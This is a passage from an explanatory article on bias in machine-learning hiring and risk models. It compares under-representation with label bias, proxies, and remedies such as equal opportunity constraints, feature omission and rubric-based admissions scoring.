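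The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the data. With this approach, which the paper calls *exploration*, the company uses interviews partly to learn about people it knows little about.

In a simplified calculation, the bonus changes which group ranks first when the file holds few women. With 240 women in the file, 60 of them suitable, the estimate of 25% is fairly certain, and the bonus raises it only to about 30%. The men stay ahead because their estimate rises from 40% to 43%. With only 16 women, 4 of them suitable, the estimate would still be 25%, but the bonus would raise it to about 46%, and the company would interview women first. If those women did no better than expected, the bonus would shrink as the results came in.

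Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on the 39,947 applications received from January 2018 to April 2019. Each algorithm selected as many people to interview as the recruiters had. About 13% of these applicants were Black or Hispanic, and 34% were women.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share of those chosen | Hired, of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
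| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants but chose more women than the recruiters did. The same hiring records can therefore count against one disadvantaged group and in favour of another. At this company, women made up a third of both applicants and hires, while Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

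The exploring model chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants, with what looks like a small drop in the hiring rate. This suggests that the standard model gave them low scores partly because it lacked data. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried making the standard model choose each group in proportion to its share of the applicants. Its estimated hiring rate then fell to about 10%, which they attribute to having to fill fixed numbers in every batch, whether the batch was strong or weak.

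The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from people with similar records whom the company did interview, which is reasonable if recruiters have no useful information about applicants beyond what is in those records.

As a further check, they looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter happened to be lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored above average and 6.3% of those it scored below average. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. These differences are in the direction expected if the scores predict hiring, but they are small compared with their margins of error. The standard model had a much clearer effect on racial makeup. Only 4.5% of the borderline applicants it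 scored high were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those it scored low.

The study was also a simulation on old records. The algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm improved over the 16 months.

The label is a more basic limitation, because "hired" means that the company's interviewers liked the candidate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that those interviewers may be biased too. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers in their comparison. Among these, the people the recruiters would have been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating. Workers with higher scores from the algorithms got slightly better ratings, but the difference was not always larger than chance could explain. This is too little evidence to show that the algorithms found better employees.

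Extra interviews would help the invented laboratory company if it had interviewed too few women to judge them properly. But if the managers who marked down 36 suitable women also conduct the extra ones, they will reject more suitable women, and the model will predict with more confidence that women are unsuitable.

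## Which kind of bias does more damage when each is added on purpose?

Real hiring records can contain several faults at once, which makes it hard to tell how much harm each one causes. Researchers can measure each effect separately by adding one fault of known size to the training records in an existing dataset, then testing the model on unaltered records. If nothing else changes, any extra harm comes from the added fault.

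In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately added bias to seven datasets. They concluded that label bias is more harmful than under-representation in training data, and that researchers have overemphasised under-representation.

### Removing people and flipping labels

Five of the datasets are tables. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Folktables holds newer census data on who has a job. Compas covers reoffending, German covers loans, and Crime covers the rate of violent crime in American communities. The other two contain medical images. NIH has chest X-rays, and Fitzpatrick17k has photographs of skin conditions.

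In one set of tests, Ceccon and colleagues removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's training records. In another, they kept all the records but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label always meant the more desirable result for the person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis that could lead to treatment. The models did not receive the protected attribute as an input.

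The table shows the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten training runs. A gap of 0.08 means the model recognises eight more of every 100 truly positive people in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Nothing added | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
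| Adult, unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

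Removing people widened the gap by a statistically significant amount only for women in Adult and NIH. Flipping every positive label did so in six of the eight rows. In NIH, the share of women's diseases that the model detected fell from 44% to 3%.

In the Adult dataset, about 114 of every 1,000 women earn more than $50,000, so flipping 20% of their positive labels changes about 23 records. Those 23 false labels widened the gap as much as removing all 1,000 women did.

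Removing unmarried people from the Adult training data even helped them, raising the model's true positive rate for them from 29% to 37%. In these data, 45% of married people have high incomes but only 7% of unmarried people do, so a model trained without unmarried people has less opportunity to learn to predict lower incomes for them.

### Random and selective removal

Ceccon and colleagues removed people from each group without regard to their outcomes, which is the mildest form of underrepresentation. Suppose a model can tell from the other features who is a woman, and it predicts a high income for anyone whose chance of having one exceeds 50%. The table shows how four versions of the training data would affect women.

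| Change to the women's records | Learned chance for a woman whose true chance is 60% | True chance a woman needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| 80% removed at random | 60% | 50% |
| 20% of high earners removed | 55% | 56% |
| 20% of high earners relabelled as low earners | 48% | 63% |

Random removal leaves the proportions of high and low earners unchanged. Removing only high earners distorts them, but less than relabelling does, because each relabelled woman also becomes a false example of a low earner. The experiment shows that random removal does less harm than false labels, but it did not test selective removal.

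Baumann and four co-authors tested both kinds of gap in 2023, using synthetic data. Their equations generated 100,000 imaginary people, each with a group, a level of resources such as salary, a category such as neighbourhood, and a true outcome. When they added no bias, the model was right 86% of the time and treated both groups alike. Removing members of one group at random made no difference until almost none were left. But when they kept mainly the group's poorer members, the two groups' selection rates and true positive rates differed widely.

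The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The training and test cases came from the same altered data, so the group really was poorer in the test as well. Part of the gap in selection rates therefore accurately reflected the people in the test.

### Why proxies for the protected attribute make label bias worse

False labels affect women in particular only if the model can tell who is a woman, so Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to guess the protected attribute from the other features. They scored it by its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the groups. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, 0.99 for marital status, 0.98 in Crime and 0.998 in NIH, but only 0.69 in Compas and 0.68 in Folktables. The four datasets where the protected attribute was easiest to guess also had the four widest gaps when all the positive labels were flipped.

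Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain the connection with the law of total probability. For a person with features x, the model learns

learned chance = P(man given x) × men's recorded rate at x + P(woman given x) × women's recorded rate at x

Suppose men and women with features x both have a 70% chance of a positive outcome, and someone flips a share of the women's positive labels to negative. With perfect proxies for gender, the probability that a person with features x is a woman is either 1 or 0, so the model predicts each group's own rate in the altered labels. With no proxies and equal numbers of men and women, that probability is one half, so the model predicts the average of the two rates for everyone.

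| Share of women's positive labels flipped | Perfect proxies: men | Perfect proxies: women | No proxies: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 42% | 56% |
| 80% | 70% | 14% | 42% |

If the cut-off is 50%, perfect proxies make the model reject these women and accept the men in both rows. Without proxies, the men's correct labels keep the model from rejecting the women in the first row. In the second row, the women's false labels make the model reject everybody, so the gap between the groups is zero.

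Something similar happened in Compas, where a positive label meant that a person did not reoffend. After Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels of African Americans, the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for them and from 85% to 22% for white people. The gap barely changed because the model became much worse for both groups. A different model, a support vector classifier, ended with a rate of zero for both groups, which meets equal opportunity perfectly. False labels can therefore do a lot of harm even when the gap in the table is small.

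Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less, especially in Adult.

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases in eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and tested the models on the original labels. The models could identify the group with an AUC ranging from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. As it rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, likewise found that models exaggerate a bias in their data mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise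 than what the model is meant to predict.

Baumann's synthetic data show that whether a developer should hide a person's group from a model depends on whether the labels or the features are biased. When the labels were biased and no other feature revealed the group, hiding it removed the harm completely. When a feature was biased instead, such as a test score that understated one group's skills, hiding the group caused harm, because the model could no longer correct the scores the way it can correct oximeter readings.

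### False labels can also spoil the cut-off

Developers often use a separate set of records, called a validation set, to choose a model's cut-off. If the validation set contains the same false labels as the training data, its false labels can do more damage than those in the training data.

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) showed this with a model that classified mammograms as dense or not dense. Their groups were three makes of scanner, which a model could tell apart perfectly. For one make at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories. They then set the cut-off so that the model would wrongly classify 10% of the non-dense validation images as dense.

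| Scanner with false labels | True positive rate, no false labels | False labels in training only | False labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic, 89% of images | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Fujifilm, 2.7% of images | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

When the model correctly calls an image dense but the image was mislabelled as not dense, this counts as a false positive in validation. With many such images, the false positive rate looks too high, and the developer raises the cut-off until the model misses nearly half of the truly dense images. Correct validation labels prevented this for Hologic but helped Fujifilm much less, because the other scanners supply most of the images and largely determine the cut-off.

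### Is it better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a disadvantaged group with some false labels is better off left out of the training data. They flipped 20% of the positive labels and compared models trained with and without the group. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, and they concluded that omission may be preferable when labels are even weakly biased.

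The evidence for this is thin. In five of the six cases, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. For women in Adult, for example, it was 0.01, give or take 0.08. The exception was unmarried people in Adult, whose gap shrank by 0.13, give or take 0.06. But leaving them out reduced their gap by 0.07 even with no labels flipped, so false labels explain only part of that improvement.

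A smaller gap also does not always mean a better model, as Compas shows. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group is scarce, they recommend using that data first to test models, since a developer cannot measure how a model treats people missing from the test data.

### Three measures and a bias profile

Developers usually do not know which faults a dataset contains, so Ceccon and colleagues proposed three measures that do not require a separate set of correct records.

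- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. If 68% of the people are men and 32% are women, it is 0.36.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It compares how well a model's scores separate recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group.
- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a model that guesses the protected attribute from the other features.

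Separation difference is the average of two gaps. The first is the AUC among men minus the AUC among women. The second is how often a positive man scores higher than a negative woman, minus how often a positive woman scores higher than a negative man. If the AUCs are 0.90 and 0.80 and the other two rates are 0.95 and 0.75, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, and the separation difference is 0.15. Random false labels tend to increase it because some women who look like high earners are now labeled as low earners, so the model seems to rank women badly.

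When Ceccon and colleagues added each kind of bias in turn, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly flat. The main exception was the Compas dataset, where separation difference hardly changed when labels were flipped.

Together, the three measures form what they call a *Data Bias Profile*, which is meant to predict how likely a model is to discriminate and whether removing proxies would help. They demonstrated it on two datasets. Adult, grouped by marital status, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables had neither. As expected from these profiles, the ordinary model was much less fair on Adult. Removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced the unfairness on Adult but barely reduced it on Folktables.

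Two datasets are a small test, and the profile has no thresholds for how much bias is too much. Separation difference can also miss prejudice that follows a consistent rule. If managers reject every suitable woman who has taken a career break, as in the earlier example, a model given career breaks as an input will easily predict those false labels, and its scores will still separate the women's recorded positives from their recorded negatives. A high value may also mean only that the features predict women's outcomes less well. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish distorted data from accurate data about groups that differ.

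### Correct labels by assumption

Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, meaning only that they are random samples of the original data. If the original labels are unfair to a group, a model scores better by repeating that unfairness. Compas is a clear example because its records of reoffending depend on arrests. Jones and colleagues and Stanley and colleagues also assume that their original medical labels are unbiased.

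The experiment also leaves out historical bias. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, and the experiment uses that difference as ground truth. Baumann did add historical bias, and gaps between the groups grew as it increased. But *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that historical bias and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in Baumann's equations. They differ only in whether the experimenter counts the lowered outcome as real. An injection experiment therefore can't settle which of the two does more damage.

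The datasets are also narrow. Several are old benchmarks that fairness researchers have used many times, and the German dataset records loans in Deutsche Marks, a currency that no longer exists. Results for some small groups were also unstable. For young people in the German dataset, the gap before any bias was added was 0.07 ± 0.13.

However, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different task. It examined models that outline structures in medical images and perform unequally across age groups. Balancing the number of difficult cases left the performance gap unchanged, but training on biased labels widened it by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066.

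### Why faces and bridegrooms came out differently

Commercial software misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women, and an image classifier mistook Indian bridegrooms for chain mail. Many papers, including *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), attribute failures of this kind to under-representation. These failures are puzzling if under-representation matters so little.

The two sets of findings are compatible if, as suggested earlier, a shortage of records does most harm where the link between features and outcome differs between groups. Age and schooling probably predict employment in much the same way for white and non-white Americans, which would explain why removing every non-white person from the training data in Folktables lowered the model's true positive rate for them only from 79% to 78%. By contrast, a bridegroom in Hyderabad may wear nothing that a model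 has learned to associate with American weddings, so more American photographs would not help it recognise him.

The results for women in Adult also fit this explanation. Removing 80% of the women from the training data made almost no difference, but removing all of them lowered the true positive rate for women from 53% to 41%. One possible reason is that Adult records family roles, and a model trained only on men has no examples of wives. When 80% were removed, the few thousand women left may have been enough for the model to learn how being a wife relates to income.

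Scarcity can also matter in less visual tasks. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) analyses software that grades students' answers, where few of the examples come from students still learning English. Other students' answers mostly determine where the model sets the cutoff for a high score. The paper argues that the model will then tend to give too many high scores to the other students and too few to the English learners, making the gap in predicted scores wider than the gap in the data.

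The Fitzpatrick17k result is harder to explain, because skin conditions can look different on dark skin. Yet removing all the pictures of dark skin widened the gap only from 0.09 to 0.11, which is within the variation between runs. Such pictures made up only 14% of the collection, so the model may have had too few to learn much from. In that case, removing them would make little difference, but adding thousands more might still have helped. In NIH, where women supplied nearly half of the X-rays, removing their X-rays did cause a significant loss, in line with what Larrazabal and colleagues found when they varied the mix of men and women in the same collection.

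## Which remedy works for which source?

Adding women's X-rays would improve a model trained only on men's because it changes s, the step that determines whose records the team has. Suresh and Guttag argue that a remedy should target the step that caused the harm. Collecting more data changes s but not r, t or the world itself, so it is unlikely to help with measurement or historical bias.

To fix measurement bias, a team has to change r or t, for instance by giving annotators better instructions or choosing a different label. But better labels don't make up for people missing from the data. Suresh and Guttag warn that in that case it may also be misguided to change the learned function f, for example by training with a different objective.

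A team can use sampling (s) to counter historical bias only if it deliberately over-samples some people and under-samples others, so that the development sample no longer shows the pattern found in society.

They chose not to publish a checklist of remedies because it might suggest that a complete, universal set of solutions exists. Their caution seems right, since their argument is better for ruling remedies out than for finding one that will succeed. For example, biased ratings call for a change to t, but a second panel of raters may be as prejudiced as the first. The argument also doesn't prove that a remedy must change the faulty step itself, since a change elsewhere might make up for the fault.

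### How a model comes to reject a whole group

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that some remedies can make up for missing or mislabelled records. They imagine an advantaged group with correct records and a disadvantaged group with faulty ones. In each group, the most accurate possible rule uses people's features to sort them into promising and unpromising, and accepts the promising ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

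- **r** is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. (It has nothing to do with the measurement function r.)
- **η** is the chance that the most accurate rule is wrong about a person.
- **β** is the share of the disadvantaged group's suitable members who remain in the records.
- **ν** is the share of those remaining members whom raters mislabel as unsuitable.

Suppose 180 women apply for a job and half of them look promising. The rule judges two thirds of the women correctly (η = 1/3), one third of the suitable women appear in the records (β = 1/3), and no one is mislabelled.

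| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable, in the records | Unsuitable, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising women | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Unpromising women | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Most of the promising women are suitable, so the company should accept them. But in the records, the unsuitable ones outnumber the suitable ones by 30 to 20. A program that minimises errors on these records will reject every woman, promising or not.

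The model starts to reject everyone when (1 − η)β falls below η. If η is one third, this happens once more than half of the suitable women are missing. It also happens if raters mislabel more than a quarter of the suitable women. This lower threshold fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that flipping labels does more harm than removing people.

### Why equal opportunity can undo the damage

Suppose 360 men also apply, with correct records and the same proportions. Of the 180 promising men, 120 are suitable, and of the 180 unpromising men, 60 are suitable. The company now requires its model to satisfy equal opportunity on the records it has, by accepting the same share of the men and women recorded as suitable.

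The most accurate rule still passes this check. Suitable women went missing at random, so 20 of the 30 who remain are promising, the same two-thirds share as among the men. A model that rejects every woman fails the check unless it also rejects every man, which would make it much less accurate.

| What the model does | Errors on men | Errors on women in the records | Total errors | Equal opportunity |
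|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts promising men, rejects all women | 120 | 30 | 150 | No |
| Accepts promising men and women | 120 | 40 | 160 | Yes |
| Rejects everyone | 180 | 30 | 210 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 180 | 90 | 270 | Yes |

Without the requirement, the program picks the first row. With it, the program picks the second, which is the most accurate rule for the real applicants. Blum and Stangl prove that no other rule that meets the requirement does better on the records, as long as the disadvantaged group is not too large and the features predict well enough. When the only fault is missing suitable people, the condition is

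(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

In the example, the left side is 5/27. If people are also mislabelled, equal opportunity still works when the group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. This holds however many people are missing or mislabelled, short of all of them, and the company doesn't need to know β or ν.

Equal opportunity is a partial counterexample to the idea that a remedy must target the faulty step, because it changes f but can make up for a fault in s or t.

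### Where other remedies fail

The table shows whether each remedy recovers the most accurate rule, according to Blum and Stangl.

| Remedy | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No (doubtful) | No |

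Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which mislabelling distorts. Suppose the most accurate rule is never wrong, half of 100 women are suitable, and raters wrongly label 10 of those 50 as unsuitable. The rule correctly accepts these 10 women, but the records count them as false positives. The false positive rate is then 10 out of 60 for women and zero for men, so the best rule violates equalized odds. Leaving suitable women out of the data does not cause this problem, because it does not turn anyone into a false positive.

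Reweighting gives extra weight to the women recorded as suitable until their share matches the men's. In the example with 180 women, each of the 30 recorded as suitable would count three times. The promising women would then count as 60 suitable to 30 unsuitable, as they should.

It fails when two faults hide each other. Suppose a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women (60 of 240) are suitable, and the most accurate rule identifies them perfectly. If the records are missing two thirds of the unsuitable women, and raters have labelled half of the suitable women unsuitable, the data show 30 suitable women out of 120, which is still a quarter.

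| | In reality | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable women labelled suitable | 60 | 30 |
| Suitable women labelled unsuitable | 0 | 30 |
| Unsuitable women | 180 | 60 |
| Share labelled suitable | 25% | 25% |

Reweighting changes nothing here because the share of women recorded as suitable already matches the men's. But the labels for the women who are actually suitable are split 30 to 30, so a model makes as many errors against those labels by accepting all of these women as by rejecting them all. If raters mislabel 36 of them instead of 30, the recorded share falls to 20%, and reweighting counts each of the 24 correctly labelled women as one and a third. Their weighted total is 32, still fewer than 36, so the model rejects every woman.

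Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the records, since the records no longer reflect the true mix of applicants. If half of each group is suitable but half of the suitable women are missing, only a third of the women in the records are suitable. A model required to accept equal shares of men and women must then accept some unsuitable women or turn away some suitable men.

Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity has similar problems with mislabelling does not seem to follow. A false label does not change anyone's features, so the most accurate rule still accepts equal shares of men and women. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. With mislabelling alone, their conditions reduce to 2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η, which holds in the example with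 360 men and 180 women even if raters mislabel half of the suitable women. Their conditions are less convincing when people are missing from the data, because the derivation treats each group's mix of applicants as unchanged. In Baumann's simulations, demographic parity also reduced every measured gap between groups when the label or a feature was measured wrongly.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that both groups have the same base rate, which rules out historical bias. Suppose the local college has kept women out of its laboratory course, so that 40% of men but 25% of women look promising, and the most accurate rule is wrong about one person in ten. Even with perfect records, that rule accepts 86% of the suitable men and 75% of the suitable women. This violates equal opportunity, so a company that imposes the requirement has to use a less accurate rule. The company may have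 good reasons to do so, but it is no longer correcting an error in its data.

Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates for some settings, such as when groups commit a crime at similar rates but police arrest them for it at very different rates. They accept that the assumption may be unrealistic in other settings.

The proof also assumes that suitable members of the group are wrongly recorded as unsuitable at random. If managers record exactly the suitable women who have taken career breaks as unsuitable, as in the earlier hiring example, no woman with a break appears among those recorded as suitable. A model can then reject every woman who has taken a break and still meet equal opportunity on the records.

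Sharma and Deshpande relaxed another assumption, that the most accurate rule is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. They proved that the result still holds if the chance of error varies from person to person up to a limit. It also extends to much messier data if the model may leave unclear cases undecided and its remaining decisions would satisfy equal opportunity on correct data. A person could then decide the unclear cases.

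Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data is enough. They simulated the case of missing suitable people, with equalized odds as the remedy, a minority making up 20% of the population, and η set to 0.4. They then trained a model with seven adjustable numbers and measured how often its decisions matched those of the most accurate rule.

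| Training examples | Average match with the most accurate rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 3,000 examples, the remedy did worse than no remedy when a fifth or less of the minority's suitable members were missing. Larger models would probably need even more data, and many employers have far fewer than 30,000 records.

Akpinar and colleagues then broke the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 examples each time. When the base rate was 80% in the majority and 50% in the minority, the model matched the most accurate rule for only 42% of the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its decisions about the minority also got worse when one group's labels were less reliable than the other's, as the theory predicts for equalized odds. These results come from one simulated setting and don't test equal opportunity, the more robust of the two requirements.

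A further obstacle is that the model must know or be able to infer each person's group. Isley and colleagues think that American universities probably cannot legally give an admissions model explicit demographic features such as gender.

### Finding a better label

The most direct remedy for a bad label is to replace it with a better one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they trained a model to predict illness instead of cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes comparing possible labels in advance with a measure called AEquity, which is based on how learnable each group's data are. On the same health-care problem, the Black and White patients at highest predicted risk differed by 0.47 on this measure when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero when the label was the number of active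 chronic illnesses.

If good labels are expensive, a team can collect them for a small sample. *ProbLog4Fairness* describes a method in which developers specify which kind of bias they think is present and how common it is, so that training can account for it. They can use such a sample to estimate how common the bias is.

Without better labels, general-purpose fairness methods may do little. Parikh and colleagues tested several on models that outline parts of faces, after adding bias to the training outlines. At the highest level of bias, three standard methods left the gap in accuracy between groups at about 12 percentage points, roughly the same as without them. *FairSelect* (2026) tested fairness methods on a real clinical task, and only a minority of the runs that used a single method improved fairness. Many others had no effect or widened the gaps between groups. The study did not sort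 these failures by the source of the bias, so a poor match between remedy and source is only one possible explanation.

Such methods can also make a problem harder to see. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses cost as its label and makes its model satisfy equalized odds. The model would pass this check even if the minority patients it selects were sicker than the other patients it selects.

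### Leaving out features

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a label is a biased proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real outcome worse. The usual practice of giving a model every available feature, on the theory that it will ignore the useless ones, can therefore backfire.

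The main example is a model that uses past arrests to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests but live in areas that the police watch to different degrees, and that people's offending tends to drift halfway back towards an average of six offences a year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
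| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood if it can, and will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. But a judge who reads the prediction as a risk of crime will detain the wrong person. If the model can't use the neighbourhood, it gives both people the same score, which is a less wrong estimate of that risk.

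For models that predict the label as well as their features allow, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

error with the feature − error without it ≥ −2 × average covariance of the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome

The errors are average squared errors in predicting the true outcome, and the covariance is calculated among people who are alike in all the other features. If the covariance is negative, the right side is positive and the fuller model is worse. A team should leave out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it goes with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. If the label's errors are purely random, more features help, as developers expect.

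A team can use its data to calculate how the feature relates to the proxy, but not how it relates to an outcome that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from an American county. They had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions about how it varied with neighbourhood. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others.

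For health care, researchers could check the answer using a dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, with artificial records that resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Both models had the same label, so the improvement came from the choice of features alone.

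This remedy suits a faulty label but can do harm when the fault is in a feature, as with the oximeter.

### Admissions scores with bias added

A feature such as gender is harder to leave out of text, because a résumé or a letter hints at it in many ways. Isley and colleagues studied this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, with some random variation, and tried values of b from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and, for each model, simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants.

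The standard approach was to turn each document into a text embedding, which is like a word embedding but for a longer text. The researchers left out explicit demographic features, but applicants' gender could still be predicted from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. As the bias grew, the share of women among those admitted fell almost to zero, and the average original score of those admitted also fell.

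By the formula given earlier for prejudiced labels, the model's bias should be about −0.64 + 2b × 0.91. The first term is the small disadvantage for men that the model showed before anyone altered the scores, and 0.91 measures how strongly the embeddings respond to a change of gender in an application. At the largest value of b, the male version of an application should score about 3.9 points more than the female version. The measured bias broadly followed this prediction.

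Three common remedies had problems:

- **Redaction** removes names, pronouns and other signs of gender before the computer makes the embeddings. A model could still guess gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3%, so the bias in the labels could still get through.
- **Orthogonalization** removes whatever in the embeddings is correlated with gender. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, which penalises women if they are the better-qualified applicants. The admitted class had lower original scores than under the rubric method described below, and a moderate bias remained.
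- **Marginalization** averages the scores for a male and a female version of each application. Swapping the gender then makes no difference, but the method admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric method and a weaker class.

Marginalization failed because it averaged out the model's use of gender without fixing the embeddings. The embeddings missed some of the qualifications that women were more likely to have, and the original model had used gender to make up for them.

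Isley and colleagues' own method starts by defining what the decision should depend on. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects, the seniority of past jobs and the strength of a recommendation. A language model then filled in the measures for each applicant. The rubric left out demographic details, and a model could predict gender from the completed measures with an AUC of only 61.7%.

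Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped an applicant's gender. They also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores, no matter how much bias was added. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory suggests, adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the altered scores but worsened predictions of the original ones.

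The test favoured the rubric, because the researchers treated the officers' scores as correct and based the rubric on the guide the officers used to produce them. If the guide undervalued something that women tend to do, the rubric would probably repeat the mistake. As a partial check, the researchers ran a similar experiment on students who had already enrolled, using first-year grades in core quantitative courses instead of the officers' scores. The rubric again led to the choice of students with better grades.

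The researchers also found a limit to the method. In another experiment, they added points for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric included each applicant's major, so the model learned to overvalue those subjects. Swapping an applicant's gender still made almost no difference to the score, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew, eventually falling below the quality with ordinary embeddings. So a rubric can keep out prejudice that works through irrelevant signs of gender, but not prejudice about a qualification that belongs in the rubric.

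Making a rubric takes a lot of expert time, and Isley and colleagues have tested theirs on only one master's programme. They expect it to work for hiring too, wherever experts can say clearly what they are looking for.

### When the records are right

None of these label remedies can close a gap that was recorded correctly. In Baumann's simulations, addressing historical bias meant choosing between remedies with different drawbacks.

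The over-sampling that Suresh and Guttag suggest also has a drawback. If the college excluded women and the laboratory company counts each suitable woman twice, as described earlier, only 25 of every 100 women the company selects can do the job today, compared with 40 of every 100 men. Unless the company trains another 15 of every 100 women it selects, the new scores may harm the women it meant to help.

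The employer could instead pay for the course that the college denied to women, which would change who is qualified. If 36 of the 180 unsuitable women qualified, 96 of the 240 would be suitable, and correct records made after the training would show the same 40% rate as for men. This changes Y itself, so the model would need no adjustment. Training is slow, though, and a single employer may see little of the benefit if the women go to work elsewhere.

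Other changes to recruitment help only if the ratings are wrong. The Rooney Rule, which began in American football, requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate for certain jobs. Blum and Stangl took their inspiration from a mathematical study of hiring in which this rule improved both the quality of the people hired and the share from minorities. In that study, the employer underrated minority candidates, so the rule corrected a measurement bias. It would not help a woman who never took the laboratory course, because she would still lack that training at her interview.

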